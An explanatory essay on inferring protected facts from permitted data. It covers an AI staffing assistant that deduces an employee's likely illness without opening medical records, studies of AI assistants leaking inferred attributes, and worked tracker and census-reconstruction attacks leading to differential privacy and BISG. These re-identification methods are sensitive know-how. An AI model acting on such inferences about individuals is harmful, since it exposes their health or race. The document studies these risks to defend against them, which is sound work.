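# Inferring Forbidden Information from Permitted Data

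## What a rule against accessing data can mean

Organisations protect sensitive facts mainly by restricting access to the files and records that hold them. A hospital locks its patient files, and a census office publishes totals but withholds individual returns. Such restrictions do little to stop a reader who can work out the fact from material they are allowed to see. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s and usually call it the inference problem. It has become more pressing since companies began to let language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read their staff's documents and act on them.

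An imaginary company plans its staffing with an AI assistant that may read calendars, expense claims and leave dates. The assistant's instructions include "do not access medical records", and it complies by never opening the folder where the personnel department keeps doctors' letters. Similar products exist. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), a test of whether language models respect a company's access rules, cites Joule, an assistant that the software firm SAP introduced in 2023 for tasks such as salary management and travel expenses.

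One employee, Dana, has taken a day of leave every third Thursday since March. Her expense claims also include fees for cancelling several work trips. The assistant has to propose someone to lead a six-month project, so Dana's availability matters. Serious illness is one explanation for the leave and cancellations.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It needs a prior, which is the probability of illness before anyone looks at the clues, and a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times as common the clue is among the ill as among everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of employees are seriously ill at any time, that the leave pattern is 10 times as common among them, and that the cancelled trips are 8 times as common. Suppose also that the clues are independent given a person's health, meaning that within each group, showing one clue does not change the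 probability of showing the other, so the likelihood ratios multiply.

- Prior odds: 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0204
- Posterior odds: 0.0204 × 10 × 8 ≈ 1.63
- Posterior probability: 1.63 / (1 + 1.63) ≈ 0.62

A headcount gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 employees are ill. Half of the ill and 5% of the rest show the leave pattern, and 40% of the ill and 5% of the rest cancel trips. Then four ill employees and about 2.5 healthy ones show both clues, so about 62% of the employees who show both are ill.

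Together the clues raise the probability to 62%, but the leave pattern alone raises it only to 17% and the cancelled trips alone only to 14%. Lawyers and security researchers call this the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses the term for small pieces of information that leak more together than each does individually. The 62% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. A healthy employee who looks after a sick parent may also take regular days off and cancel trips. If there are many such employees, the clues tend to occur together among healthy people too, and the true probability is below 62%.

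### What access control checks

The assistant reached its conclusion without opening a medical record, and the company's security software would not have blocked it. Access control is the part of a computer system that grants or refuses requests. In a guide for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a modern version that checks attributes of the subject making the request, the object requested, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. In Dana's case, the subject is the assistant's account, the object is the leave table and the operation is "read". The policy permits that combination, so the request goes through. If the same account asks to read the medical folder, the system refuses.

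The decision concerns one request at a time. *Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979), a survey of the field, describes a common design in which the system regulates access to an object "irrespective of the values stored in that object". It also says that access controls assume that the system identifies its users correctly, that outsiders cannot get the data by stealing tapes or tapping wires, and that nobody tampers with the list of permissions. All three assumptions hold in the staffing example. The survey does not regard this sort of gap as a defect, because access controls govern stored objects and "not what happens to the information contained in these objects". Other controls have to deal with copying and deduction.

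*NCSC Technical Report 005* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), written for the US National Computer Security Center, makes a similar point about military databases. It distinguishes direct disclosure, in which the system reveals a secret, from inference, in which a user deduces the secret from what the data mean, without breaking in and often with less than full confidence.

The word "access" does not make clear which of these an instruction covers. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives two definitions. The first is the ability to use a system's resources, and the second includes the ability "to gain knowledge of the information the system contains". An engineer who writes "do not access medical records" probably has the first in mind, while Dana, if asked, might well have the second in mind.

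### Four readings of the instruction

The sentence can express at least four different rules.

An access rule forbids opening or querying a named source, such as a file, table or record. The assistant has followed this rule. An access rule is the easiest of the four to check, since a log of requests is enough.

Under a dependence rule, a system's outputs must not vary, or must not vary more than slightly, with the content of a protected source. To test this, we can replace Dana's medical file with a blank one, leave everything else alone and run the assistant again. The assistant never read the file, so its outputs would not change, and it has kept this rule too. Ashby and colleagues observe that an inference comes out the same even if the secret record never existed in the database. Computer security has a strict dependence rule called noninterference, which allows no variation at all. Statistics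 has a graded one called differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how far a published result may depend on any one person's record. The rule in Dana's case covers only her file. A rule that outputs must not vary with her health would reach much further, because it would also cover every calendar entry and expense claim that her health has affected.

A knowledge rule forbids the system to know the protected fact, or to hold a confident belief about it, by any route. *Secure Databases* (1979) gives an early formal version, which compares the facts a user may not know with the facts the user does know, including any learned outside the database. Security has failed if the two sets overlap. The assistant's 62% belief fits this scheme awkwardly because it is not exactly knowledge. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) covers such cases by setting a ceiling on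 how strongly a user may believe the secret. The assistant has broken the rule if the ceiling is 50% but not if it is 90%, although one more good clue might raise its belief above that level.

A use rule allows the inference but forbids storing it, passing it on or acting on it. So far the assistant has kept this rule too. It would break the rule by saving a note that Dana is probably ill, telling her manager, or leaving her off the project for that reason. One advantage of a use rule is that it also covers wrong inferences. In the invented numbers, 38% of the employees who show both clues are healthy, and no rule about medical files protects a healthy employee from losing a project to a wrong guess.

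So the assistant has broken none of the four rules except the knowledge rule, and that one only if the ceiling is below 62%. It will break the use rule if it does its job carelessly.

A reply can reveal an inference without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in assistants that store private facts about a user and answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. The researchers built 950 test cases from invented people, each with records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or financial distress. They kept only tasks that the assistant could complete without those records. A second language model then read the reply and made three guesses at the attribute. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five assistant models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model still guessed it in 16.2% to 25.2% of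 cases. A case counted if any of five replies gave the attribute away, and the figures subtract the rate of lucky guesses from replies written without the sensitive records. One reply never mentioned diabetes but asked a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The privacy instruction lowered the rate for GPT-6.1-Sol from 40.8% to 25.2%, with almost no loss in task performance. These percentages may not apply to human colleagues, because the people were invented and the guesses came from a language model. But a staffing plan that gives Dana only short local assignments, with Thursdays free, would also reveal an inference without stating it.

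One small study offers some evidence about which rule people want for inferences about themselves. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users conclusions that a model had drawn from their own chat histories, and collected ratings of 215 of these inferences. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 with the platform itself using an inference, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside services using it to act on the user's behalf. This is roughly what we would expect if people wanted a use rule, since the inference is the same in each case and only the recipient and purpose differ. Some participants, however, wanted certain inferences never to be formed, which is a knowledge rule. Besides being few, the participants were comfortable with AI and, unlike Dana with her employer's assistant, had chosen the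 service.

### How derived information arises

Derived information is information that someone computes or concludes from other data instead of reading it in the source that holds it. Woodall and Brereton (2010), in *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, counted 127 inference strategies in 63 publications. Six broad routes cover most of the inferences in the later cases.

- Deduction: the permitted facts leave only one possibility. *On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* (2021), a paper on database theory, has the example of a diagnostic procedure in which every patient undergoes every examination. Anyone who learns that Jack is a patient and that the procedure includes an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, can pair the two, even if the pairing is secret.
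- Correlation: a clue makes the fact more likely without proving it. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, mention the shopper who keeps buying prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes and might therefore be pregnant.
- Linkage: someone matches records or texts from different sources that concern the same person. If a leave table lists only staff numbers, and one number has exactly the days off that appear in Dana's calendar, the number is almost certainly hers.
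- Reconstruction from aggregates: someone recovers individual records from totals. In an example from Denning and Denning, three journalists gave $8,500 to political campaigns and the two men among them gave $3,500, so the one woman gave $5,000.
- Recovery from a derived representation: someone works backwards from a processed form of the data. A company might delete a doctor's letter but keep its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the letter's meaning, in a search index. The right software can sometimes turn the numbers back into words.
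- Side knowledge: the reasoner supplies what the permitted data lack. A receipt for a glucose sensor points to diabetes only for a reader who knows what the sensor is for.

Real cases mix these. Monteiro and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her role, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can still plausibly guess all three from broad knowledge of workplaces and how people write in them.

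### Why the reasoner's capability matters

Whoever writes an access rule has to list sources, and the list is a guess about which data reveal the protected fact, limited by what the writer knows. The writer will list a folder marked "medical" but probably not dates of leave. A capable reasoner works from a different model of the world and connects the fact to many more things than the writer thought of. In the replies that Huang and colleagues examined, the cues that accompanied correct guesses included a request to go light on the salt (high blood pressure), a room away from the elevators (insomnia) and food without garlic or onion (irritable bowel syndrome).

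The likelihood ratios in Dana's case depend on the reader in the same way. Many courses of chemotherapy run in three-week cycles. A reader who knows this might assign a ratio of 10 to leave on every third Thursday. A clerk with the same files and permissions who doesn't know it sees only somewhat frequent leave, assigns a ratio of perhaps 2, and ends at about 25% instead of 62%. An access rule that protected Dana from the clerk can therefore stop protecting her when the company installs a better model, even if the rule hasn't changed.

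Radway and colleagues tested something close to this on real data. They built a phone app that asks for the usual permissions (contacts, location, photos, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders) and sends whatever data the user shares to language models, which it instructs to speculate about the user's sensitive characteristics and explain their reasoning. 465 people ran it on their own phones. The app took at most ten photos and only the current location, and the model that read calendars and contacts was Llama 3.3 70B, which was already well behind the best available. Even so, they report that the inferences were often invasive and accurate. They conclude that someone who grants access to a photo also grants access to whatever the photo allows an app to infer, and this applies equally to the staffing assistant. They expect commercial data brokers, with far more computing power, to do better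 than their prototype.

Earlier research on databases often simplified the problem by assuming that the attacker uses only what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption and doubt that it holds for real users. They list eleven kinds of information that can be used for inference. Seven come from the database itself, including the absence of a record. The other four are knowledge of what the data mean that isn't stored in the database, specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. A language model has a lot of all four, and an administrator cannot remove them by changing its permissions.

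Fixing this with a longer list of forbidden sources would leave the staffing assistant unable to tell who is free to work, because the list would have to include calendars and leave dates. Ashby and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two ordinary requirements of any organisation, keeping information from leaking and letting people see what they need for their work.

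## Recovering individual census answers from published totals

Statistical offices face a sharp form of this conflict because they collect people's answers in confidence and then publish totals computed from them. Computer scientists use the term "statistical database" for a system that answers questions about groups, such as how many women a college employs and what they earn in total, but refuses questions about one person. InformIT's textbook chapter *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes two forms. A census database holds only statistics, and an authorised user may see all of them. Other databases hold individual records that some staff may read, while everyone else may ask only for statistics. Totals for small groups can reveal one person's figure, as with the three journalists' campaign donations.

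### Subtracting one permitted total from another

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses an invented college with twelve employees to show that the obvious safeguard, a minimum group size, achieves little.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
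| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

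Suppose the system refuses any question that covers fewer than two people. It also has to refuse questions that cover more than ten, since otherwise a user could subtract the total for eleven people from the total for all twelve. A user who knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science wants her salary. The system won't give the total for female computer science professors, because that group has one member. So the user asks for two other totals:

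- Salaries of all women (5 people): $90,000
- Salaries of all women who are not computer science professors (4 people): $75,000

Only Dodd is in the first group but not the second, so she earns $15,000. Subtracting the headcounts in the same way gives 5 − 4 = 1, which confirms that nobody else fits her description. The second group is the "tracker" of the paper's title.

This version works only on someone the user can already describe. A general tracker removes that limit. It can be any group that includes at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves out at least twice the minimum, which here means a group of four to eight, such as the seven men. To get a forbidden total for some group C, the user asks for the totals for "C or male" and "C or female", adds them, and subtracts the total for the whole college. Everyone is in at least one of the two groups, and only members of C are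 in both, so the subtraction leaves the total for C. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The same tracker works for every other question the system refuses.

A general tracker can exist even if the minimum is raised to a quarter of the database, and a more elaborate version works up to a third. At that point the system answers questions only about groups of between one third and two thirds of its population, which makes it nearly useless for statistics. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues report that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in one medical database, and a database with such varied records almost certainly has a tracker. They conclude that a designer cannot provide both complete secrecy and exact statistics about arbitrary groups.

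### How much noise is too little

An office can add random errors, or noise, to its answers. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large these errors have to be to protect privacy. They model the database as n secret bits, one per person, where a 1 might mean that the person has a certain disease. A question can pick any subset of the people, and the true answer is the number of 1s in that subset. The database's answer may differ from the true answer by at most E.

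Consider first an attacker with unlimited time, who asks about every possible subset and then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. The attacker may find a different one, but it can't be very different:

1. Let A be the set of people for whom the attacker's list has a 1 and the truth is 0.
2. One of the questions was about exactly the people in A. The true count for that question is 0, and the count from the attacker's list is the size of A.
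3. The database's answer lies within E of both counts, so A has at most 2E members.
4. The same argument covers the people for whom the list has a 0 and the truth is 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people in total.

With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100 in the published totals, the attacker gets at least 9,600 people's answers right. To stop this attack, the errors have to be a sizeable fraction of the population.

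Nobody can ask about every subset of 10,000 people, since there are 2^10,000 of them. The more practical version of the attack needs only about n(log n)² questions about random subsets of n people. It treats each unknown bit as a number between 0 and 1, solves the resulting inequalities by linear programming, which is standard and fast, and rounds the solution. This works only if the errors in the answers are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

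An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the errors are at most 5 and a list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people. A random subset contains about half of those 1,000. Some of the mistakes raise the count and others lower it, so they partly cancel, but they typically leave a gap of about 16 (half the square root of 1,000) between the list's count and the true one. The list can fit the database's answer only if the gap is 10 or less, which happens slightly less than half the time. Its chance of fitting 20,000 such answers is therefore below 1 in 2^20,000. There are only 2^10,000 possible lists, and those with more than 1,000 mistakes are even less likely to fit, so it is practically certain that any list that fits all the answers is right about more than 90% of the people. If the errors could be as large as 100, a gap of 16 would not rule out a list.

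Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, draw the practical conclusion that the noise needed for privacy leaves a database "almost useless" unless the number of questions is small compared with the database's size. But the theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the questions. A census office decides which tables to publish, so it was not obvious that those tables would be enough to recover individual answers.

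### The experiment on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau is legally required to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 it counted 308,745,538 people in about 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas on the census map, some of which have a single resident. It protected their answers by swapping some households' records between locations and then publishing totals, which came to more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. The Bureau still regarded the swapped records as confidential, so when it released individual records for research, it released only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it assumed that totals are safer than records, so it published tables for areas as small as a single block without these extra protections.

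*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers all worked for the Bureau as employees or contractors at the time, but the paper gives their own views, not the Bureau's. They used 34 tables from the main 2010 release. The block tables counted residents by race, by Hispanic origin, and by sex and age group, with separate counts of sex by age for each racial and ethnic group. Other tables gave ages in single years for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks.

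Each published count is a sum over individual records, so the tables form a very large system of equations. The unknowns are the numbers of people in each block with each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and they must be whole numbers. The team passed the equations to Gurobi, a commercial program for problems of this kind, and took the first solution that satisfied them.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The published tables show that none of them was Hispanic, that four were white and twelve Black, and that the white residents included one man aged 67 to 69. Only one list of 16 people fits these and the other published counts. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived on the block can therefore tell how the census recorded his race.

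The team then compared its national reconstruction with the confidential answers from before swapping. Of the reconstructed records, 46.6% matched on block, sex, race, ethnicity and exact age. The share rose to 91.9% when ages were grouped, because the block tables give single years of age only up to 21, so for most adults the solver could only pick an age within the right range.

An attacker can work out how far to trust a reconstruction without seeing the confidential file. For each block, the team computed the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions that fit the published tables. With ages grouped, this share was zero in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, so the tables allow only one solution for those blocks. Across the whole country, it was at most 20.1%. However, this certainty applies only to the swapped file, which matches the original answers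 for 96.4% of people overall but only 74.0% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Even where the tables allow only one solution, a record in a very small block may therefore be wrong about the person who lived there.

In the last step, the team linked the reconstructed records, which had no names, to a second file that did. It matched the two by block, sex and age, then added the reconstructed race and ethnicity to the named records. It counted a link as confirmed if the person's actual census record agreed on everything. With a file assembled from four commercial data companies, the attack produced 166.1 million links, and the team confirmed 68.5 million, or 23.9% of the people in the file. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. With a near-ideal file, taken from the census itself, the team confirmed 208.5 million links, or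 75.5% of the people whom the census had recorded well enough to identify.

### How much of the match is chance

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected to an earlier account of these results, arguing that a match means little if a random guess would have matched too. If 0.7% of the population are women aged exactly 35, a guess that such a woman lives in a block of 200 people is right about three times in four, without any reconstruction. Race is even easier to guess, because American neighbourhoods are so segregated. Ruggles and Van Riper calculated that assigning every resident the most common race and ethnicity of their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar guess using real 2010 data and called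 it a "non-attack", arguing that census data exist to support exactly such inferences.

Abowd and colleagues dispute part of the calculation. They say Ruggles and Van Riper let many guesses match the same real person, so that 50 guesses of "a woman of 35" could all count as matches to one resident, whereas their own method used each record once. But they accept that guessing does about as well as reconstruction overall. With the commercial data, the majority guess produced 76.3 million confirmed links, compared with 68.5 million for the reconstruction.

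Their main reply is that the overall rate is the wrong test. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing the majority is right for nine people and wrong for the tenth. If the tenth person had not answered the census, the tables would show only nine white residents, and nobody could infer from them that the tenth was Asian. A correct inference about that person therefore has to come from that person's own answers. So the team looked separately at people who live in a block with a single possible reconstruction, differ from the majority there, and are the block's only residents of their sex and age group. The table gives the share of links with the right race and ethnicity. The proportional guess picks at random in proportion to the block's make-up.

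| Group and attacker's file | Reconstruction | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial file | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality file | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed group, commercial file | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed group, census-quality file | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Chance cannot explain the last two rows, and the reconstruction's advantage is not limited to tiny blocks. The advantage might have seemed limited to them in 2021, when Jessica Hullman discussed the dispute in *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*. Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, took her main point to be that reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents. The later figures cover blocks of up to 99 residents. In these, the reconstruction was right more than half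 the time for 23.8 million people who differ from their block's majority, at least 32.6 percentage points better than the proportional guess.

The critics are still right that the 75.5% figure is a poor measure of harm, and far fewer people were clearly exposed. The paper's abstract mentions 3.4 million people in the most exposed group, but with census-quality data the attack linked only 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. With the commercial file it was right about 560,000, or roughly one resident in 550. An attacker would still need some luck, because this count includes only commercial records that put the right person in the right block, and an outsider couldn't tell which those were. On the other hand, the team didn't use most of the published tables, including those on households. Many people who don't mind a stranger knowing their race would mind the stranger learning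 that their child was adopted or that they lived alone in old age.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a separate objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives the respondents different identities. The first claim is compatible with the Bureau team's results, but the number of reconstructions matters less than how much they differ. If each of the roughly 1.9 million blocks without a unique solution had just two, there would be 2^1,900,000 national reconstructions, but they would all agree about the 97 million people in the other blocks, apart from exact ages within an age group.

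### Newer attacks on official statistics

In *Research highlights*, Ted describes several newer attacks by other researchers that extend these methods. Ted runs a privacy consultancy, and so has a commercial interest in the risk. Two of the attacks concern more sensitive facts than race. Keyes and Flaxman showed how someone could reconstruct the records behind two successive releases, link those that belong to the same person, and look for young people whose reported sex or gender had changed, which may reveal that they are transgender. Steed, Qing and Wu used public statistics to find households in subsidised housing that a landlord could evict for breaking occupancy rules, such as a family with three children in a one-bedroom home.

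The other two help an attacker decide which reconstructed records to believe. Dick, Dwork and colleagues ran a reconstruction many times with different random choices and ranked the records by how often each appeared. A record that appears every time is much more likely to be real than one that appears in a tenth of the runs, so the attacker can start with the most frequent. Liu, Xiao and colleagues studied smaller releases, where many different reconstructions fit the tables. Their program generates claims, such as "exactly one person in this block is 70", and then checks whether any reconstruction that fits the tables makes the claim false. If none does, the claim is certain, even though the rest of the block remains unknown. Publishing less may therefore not be enough to protect everyone, since even a small release may make a few records certain.

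### Permitted tables, protected records

The census experiment didn't need to break an access rule to reconstruct the records. The solver worked from tables that the Bureau had cleared and published, and the confidential files were used only afterwards, to check the results and to simulate a well-informed attacker. The case resembles that of Dana's leave dates in this respect, but the two differ under a dependence rule. Blanking Dana's medical file would have changed nothing, while deleting the lone Asian resident's answers would change both the tables and what an attacker could learn from them. The published totals revealed the content of the protected records, as any accurate totals must to some degree. Differential privacy, the Bureau's remedy for 2020, limits how much the totals can reveal.

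The Bureau had a rule against publishing detailed records, but it judged each release by its form. It would have rejected a file with one line per person and a block number on each, yet approved tables from which the same lines can be reconstructed. In 2022 the Bureau cleared the complete reconstructed file for publication, which makes sense because anyone with the tables and the right software can produce it. In 1979 *Secure Databases* identified this weakness in the access controls of its day, which had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

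A reviewer approving the tables one at a time would have had little reason to reject any of them. Abowd and colleagues first used 32 tables, which determined the records of 82.9 million people. They then added two tables that counted each block's residents by race, one covering everyone and the other only adults. Neither table included sex or any age detail beyond the cutoff at 18, yet adding them determined the records of another 14.3 million people.

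## The dispute over predicting a person's ethnicity from census statistics

The Census Bureau's remedy for 2020, differential privacy, came out of a proof that an older and simpler promise cannot be kept. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. This knowledge rule is very strict because it covers every fact about every person. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can satisfy it.

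### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's aim

Dwork's example treats a person's exact height as a sensitive fact. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can infer little about her height from this alone, but can calculate it exactly from the published average. The release breaks Dalenius's rule even if the database contains no record of Gross for her to withhold.

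It may seem unlikely that anyone would know such a convenient fact. But Dwork and Moni Naor proved that for any useful release there is some piece of side knowledge that works in the same way. A simplified version of their construction uses short strings of bits:

1. A useful release answers questions whose answers readers could not predict. Suppose that the answers, written as bits, are 1011.
2. Suppose that a secret about some person, also written as bits, is 0110.
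3. Compare the two strings position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The result, 1101, is the hint.
4. The hint is useless alone, because a reader who can't predict the answers can't tell which secret went into it.
5. A reader who has both the hint and the release repeats the comparison, 1101 against 1011, and gets the secret, 0110.

The full proof also covers noisy releases, where the reader sees a string slightly different from the true one. The only releases it doesn't cover are those that convey almost nothing, which is why Dwork and Naor state the result for useful databases in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*.

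Encryption can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but any intended reader of a statistical database may also be the attacker. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds no matter what the reader knows. It does not show that dangerous hints are common, and whoever constructs the one above must already know the secret.

### What differential privacy promises instead

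Dwork replaced the absolute promise with a comparison between two situations, one in which a person's record is in the data and one in which it is not. Let K be a procedure that computes a release and includes some randomness. K is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

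Here e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses ε. With ε = 1, one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 2.7. If people's records are independent, the same factor limits how much a release can change a reader's odds about one person. The table shows this limit at different values of ε for a reader who initially believes there is a 2% chance that someone has a disease. The Census Bureau used the last three values in 2021.

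| ε | Largest factor | Highest belief after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 65% |
| 12.2 | about 200,000 | 99.98% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | practically 100% |

A publisher can meet the definition by adding noise. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so random errors with an average size of 1/ε are enough if they follow the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. The block in the earlier example has nine white residents and one Asian resident. If the office publishes the number of Asian residents with ε = 1, the published figure has a 50% chance of being 1 or more if the Asian resident's record is in the data, and an 18% chance if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.7, the permitted maximum. A figure of 1 or more is therefore only weak evidence that an Asian resident lives there.

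Someone who appears in ten tables can change ten counts, so each count needs ten times as much noise for the same overall ε. The office can therefore track how much information it has already released, which the access controls of the 1970s did not allow.

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Dwork acknowledges that a "bad disclosure can still occur", but the presence of the person's own data will not be its cause. In her example, an insurer consults a database before deciding whether to cover Gross. Her chance of getting insurance hardly depends on whether her record is in the database, but the insurer may still turn her down because of what the database shows about people like her.

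### Predicting the race of 5.8 million voters

In April 2021 the Bureau applied its new system to the 2010 answers and published the results, so that outsiders could comment before it released the 2020 figures. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) mainly studied electoral districts, and found that the new data would distort how they are drawn. They also examined whether the noise made it harder to predict an individual voter's race or ethnicity. Experts make such predictions in American voting rights cases, because most states do not record race on their voter lists.

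The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two clues, a surname and an address, in the same way as the two clues about Dana's health. For each racial or ethnic group, the analyst looks up how common the surname is in the group and what share of the voter's census block the group makes up. The analyst multiplies these two numbers to get a score for each group, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get a probability. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary voter, with invented numbers.

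| Group | People with this surname, per 10,000 | Share of block | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 35% |
| Black | 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 60% |
| All others | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 5% |

BISG predicts that this voter is Black, although most people on the block are white. The calculation assumes that, within each ethnic group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Adding first and middle names requires also assuming that the names are independent of one another within each group.

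North Carolina is one of the few states whose voter list includes voters' self-reported race, so Kenny and colleagues could check about 5.8 million predictions. They took the racial makeup of each census block from the ordinary 2010 data and from two differentially private versions, and kept everything else the same. The share of wrong predictions hardly changed.

| Source of the block shares | Surname | Surname and first name | Surname, first and middle names |
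|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2010 data | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Private version, ε = 12.2 | 15.1% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Private version, ε = 4.5 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.3% |

About 70% of these voters are white, so calling everyone white would have been wrong for about 30% of them. BISG makes far fewer errors with any of the three datasets.

A little noise does little damage to the prediction. Suppose the imaginary voter's block has 100 residents, and the noise changes the count of Black residents from 20 to 22 and the count of white residents from 70 to 68. The voter's probability of being Black rises from 60% to 63%, and the prediction stays the same. The noise did not affect the surname figures because they came from other sources.

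Kenny and colleagues regard race as perhaps the most sensitive fact in the census. They point out that the Bureau had justified its new system partly by its reconstruction of the 2010 records, which could reveal the race of 17% of respondents. If anyone with a voter list can use the protected data to predict race correctly for about 90% of voters, it is reasonable to ask what the protection achieves. In their first draft, in May 2021, they wrote that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection". In the August version they conceded that accurate prediction does not necessarily violate differential privacy, but still wanted policymakers to consider it. By then the Bureau had settled on ε = 19.61, and the predictions were again about as accurate as before.

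### The smoking argument

Ten privacy researchers, including Dwork and Naor, answered the May draft in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), which compares predicting ethnicity to predicting cancer. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that the 40-year-old Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher than average. The studies date from before he was born, so they cannot have revealed his medical records. The researchers write that to call this conclusion a breach of his privacy "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

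In this comparison, a voter's name and address correspond to Mr S's smoking, and the predicted ethnicity corresponds to his cancer risk. The prediction comes from a pattern in the population, so it changes with the inputs. If the imaginary voter moves to a block that is 90% white, 5% Black and 5% other, his predicted probability of being Black falls from 60% to 24%, although he is the same person. On this view, the accuracy that worried Kenny and colleagues is a success because it shows that the protected data are still good enough for statistics.

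One can test this argument by deleting a voter's own census record and repeating the prediction. If the imaginary voter is one of the 20 Black residents in his block of 100, deleting his record lowers the estimate from 60% to 59%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the other residents' records and the surname list, as the smoking argument requires.

The test gives a different result for the only Asian resident in a block of ten. Suppose her surname is 200 times as common among Asian Americans as among white Americans. With exact block totals, BISG gives a 96% probability that she is Asian. As in the reconstruction, this depends on her own answer, and without it the probability is zero. Bun and colleagues' statement that a BISG prediction "is not about the individual" holds for most voters, but it holds for her only if the totals contain enough noise to hide her record.

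An average error rate can't show whether they do, because people in her position are too few to affect it. The Bureau's guarantee may also be too weak to settle the matter. With ε = 12.2, the definition alone would allow her record to change the probability of some output by a factor of about 200,000. That limit applies to the whole release, and the protection for one count in one block may be far better. But an ε this large can't prove Bun and colleagues' claim that the new system compromises no respondent's privacy.

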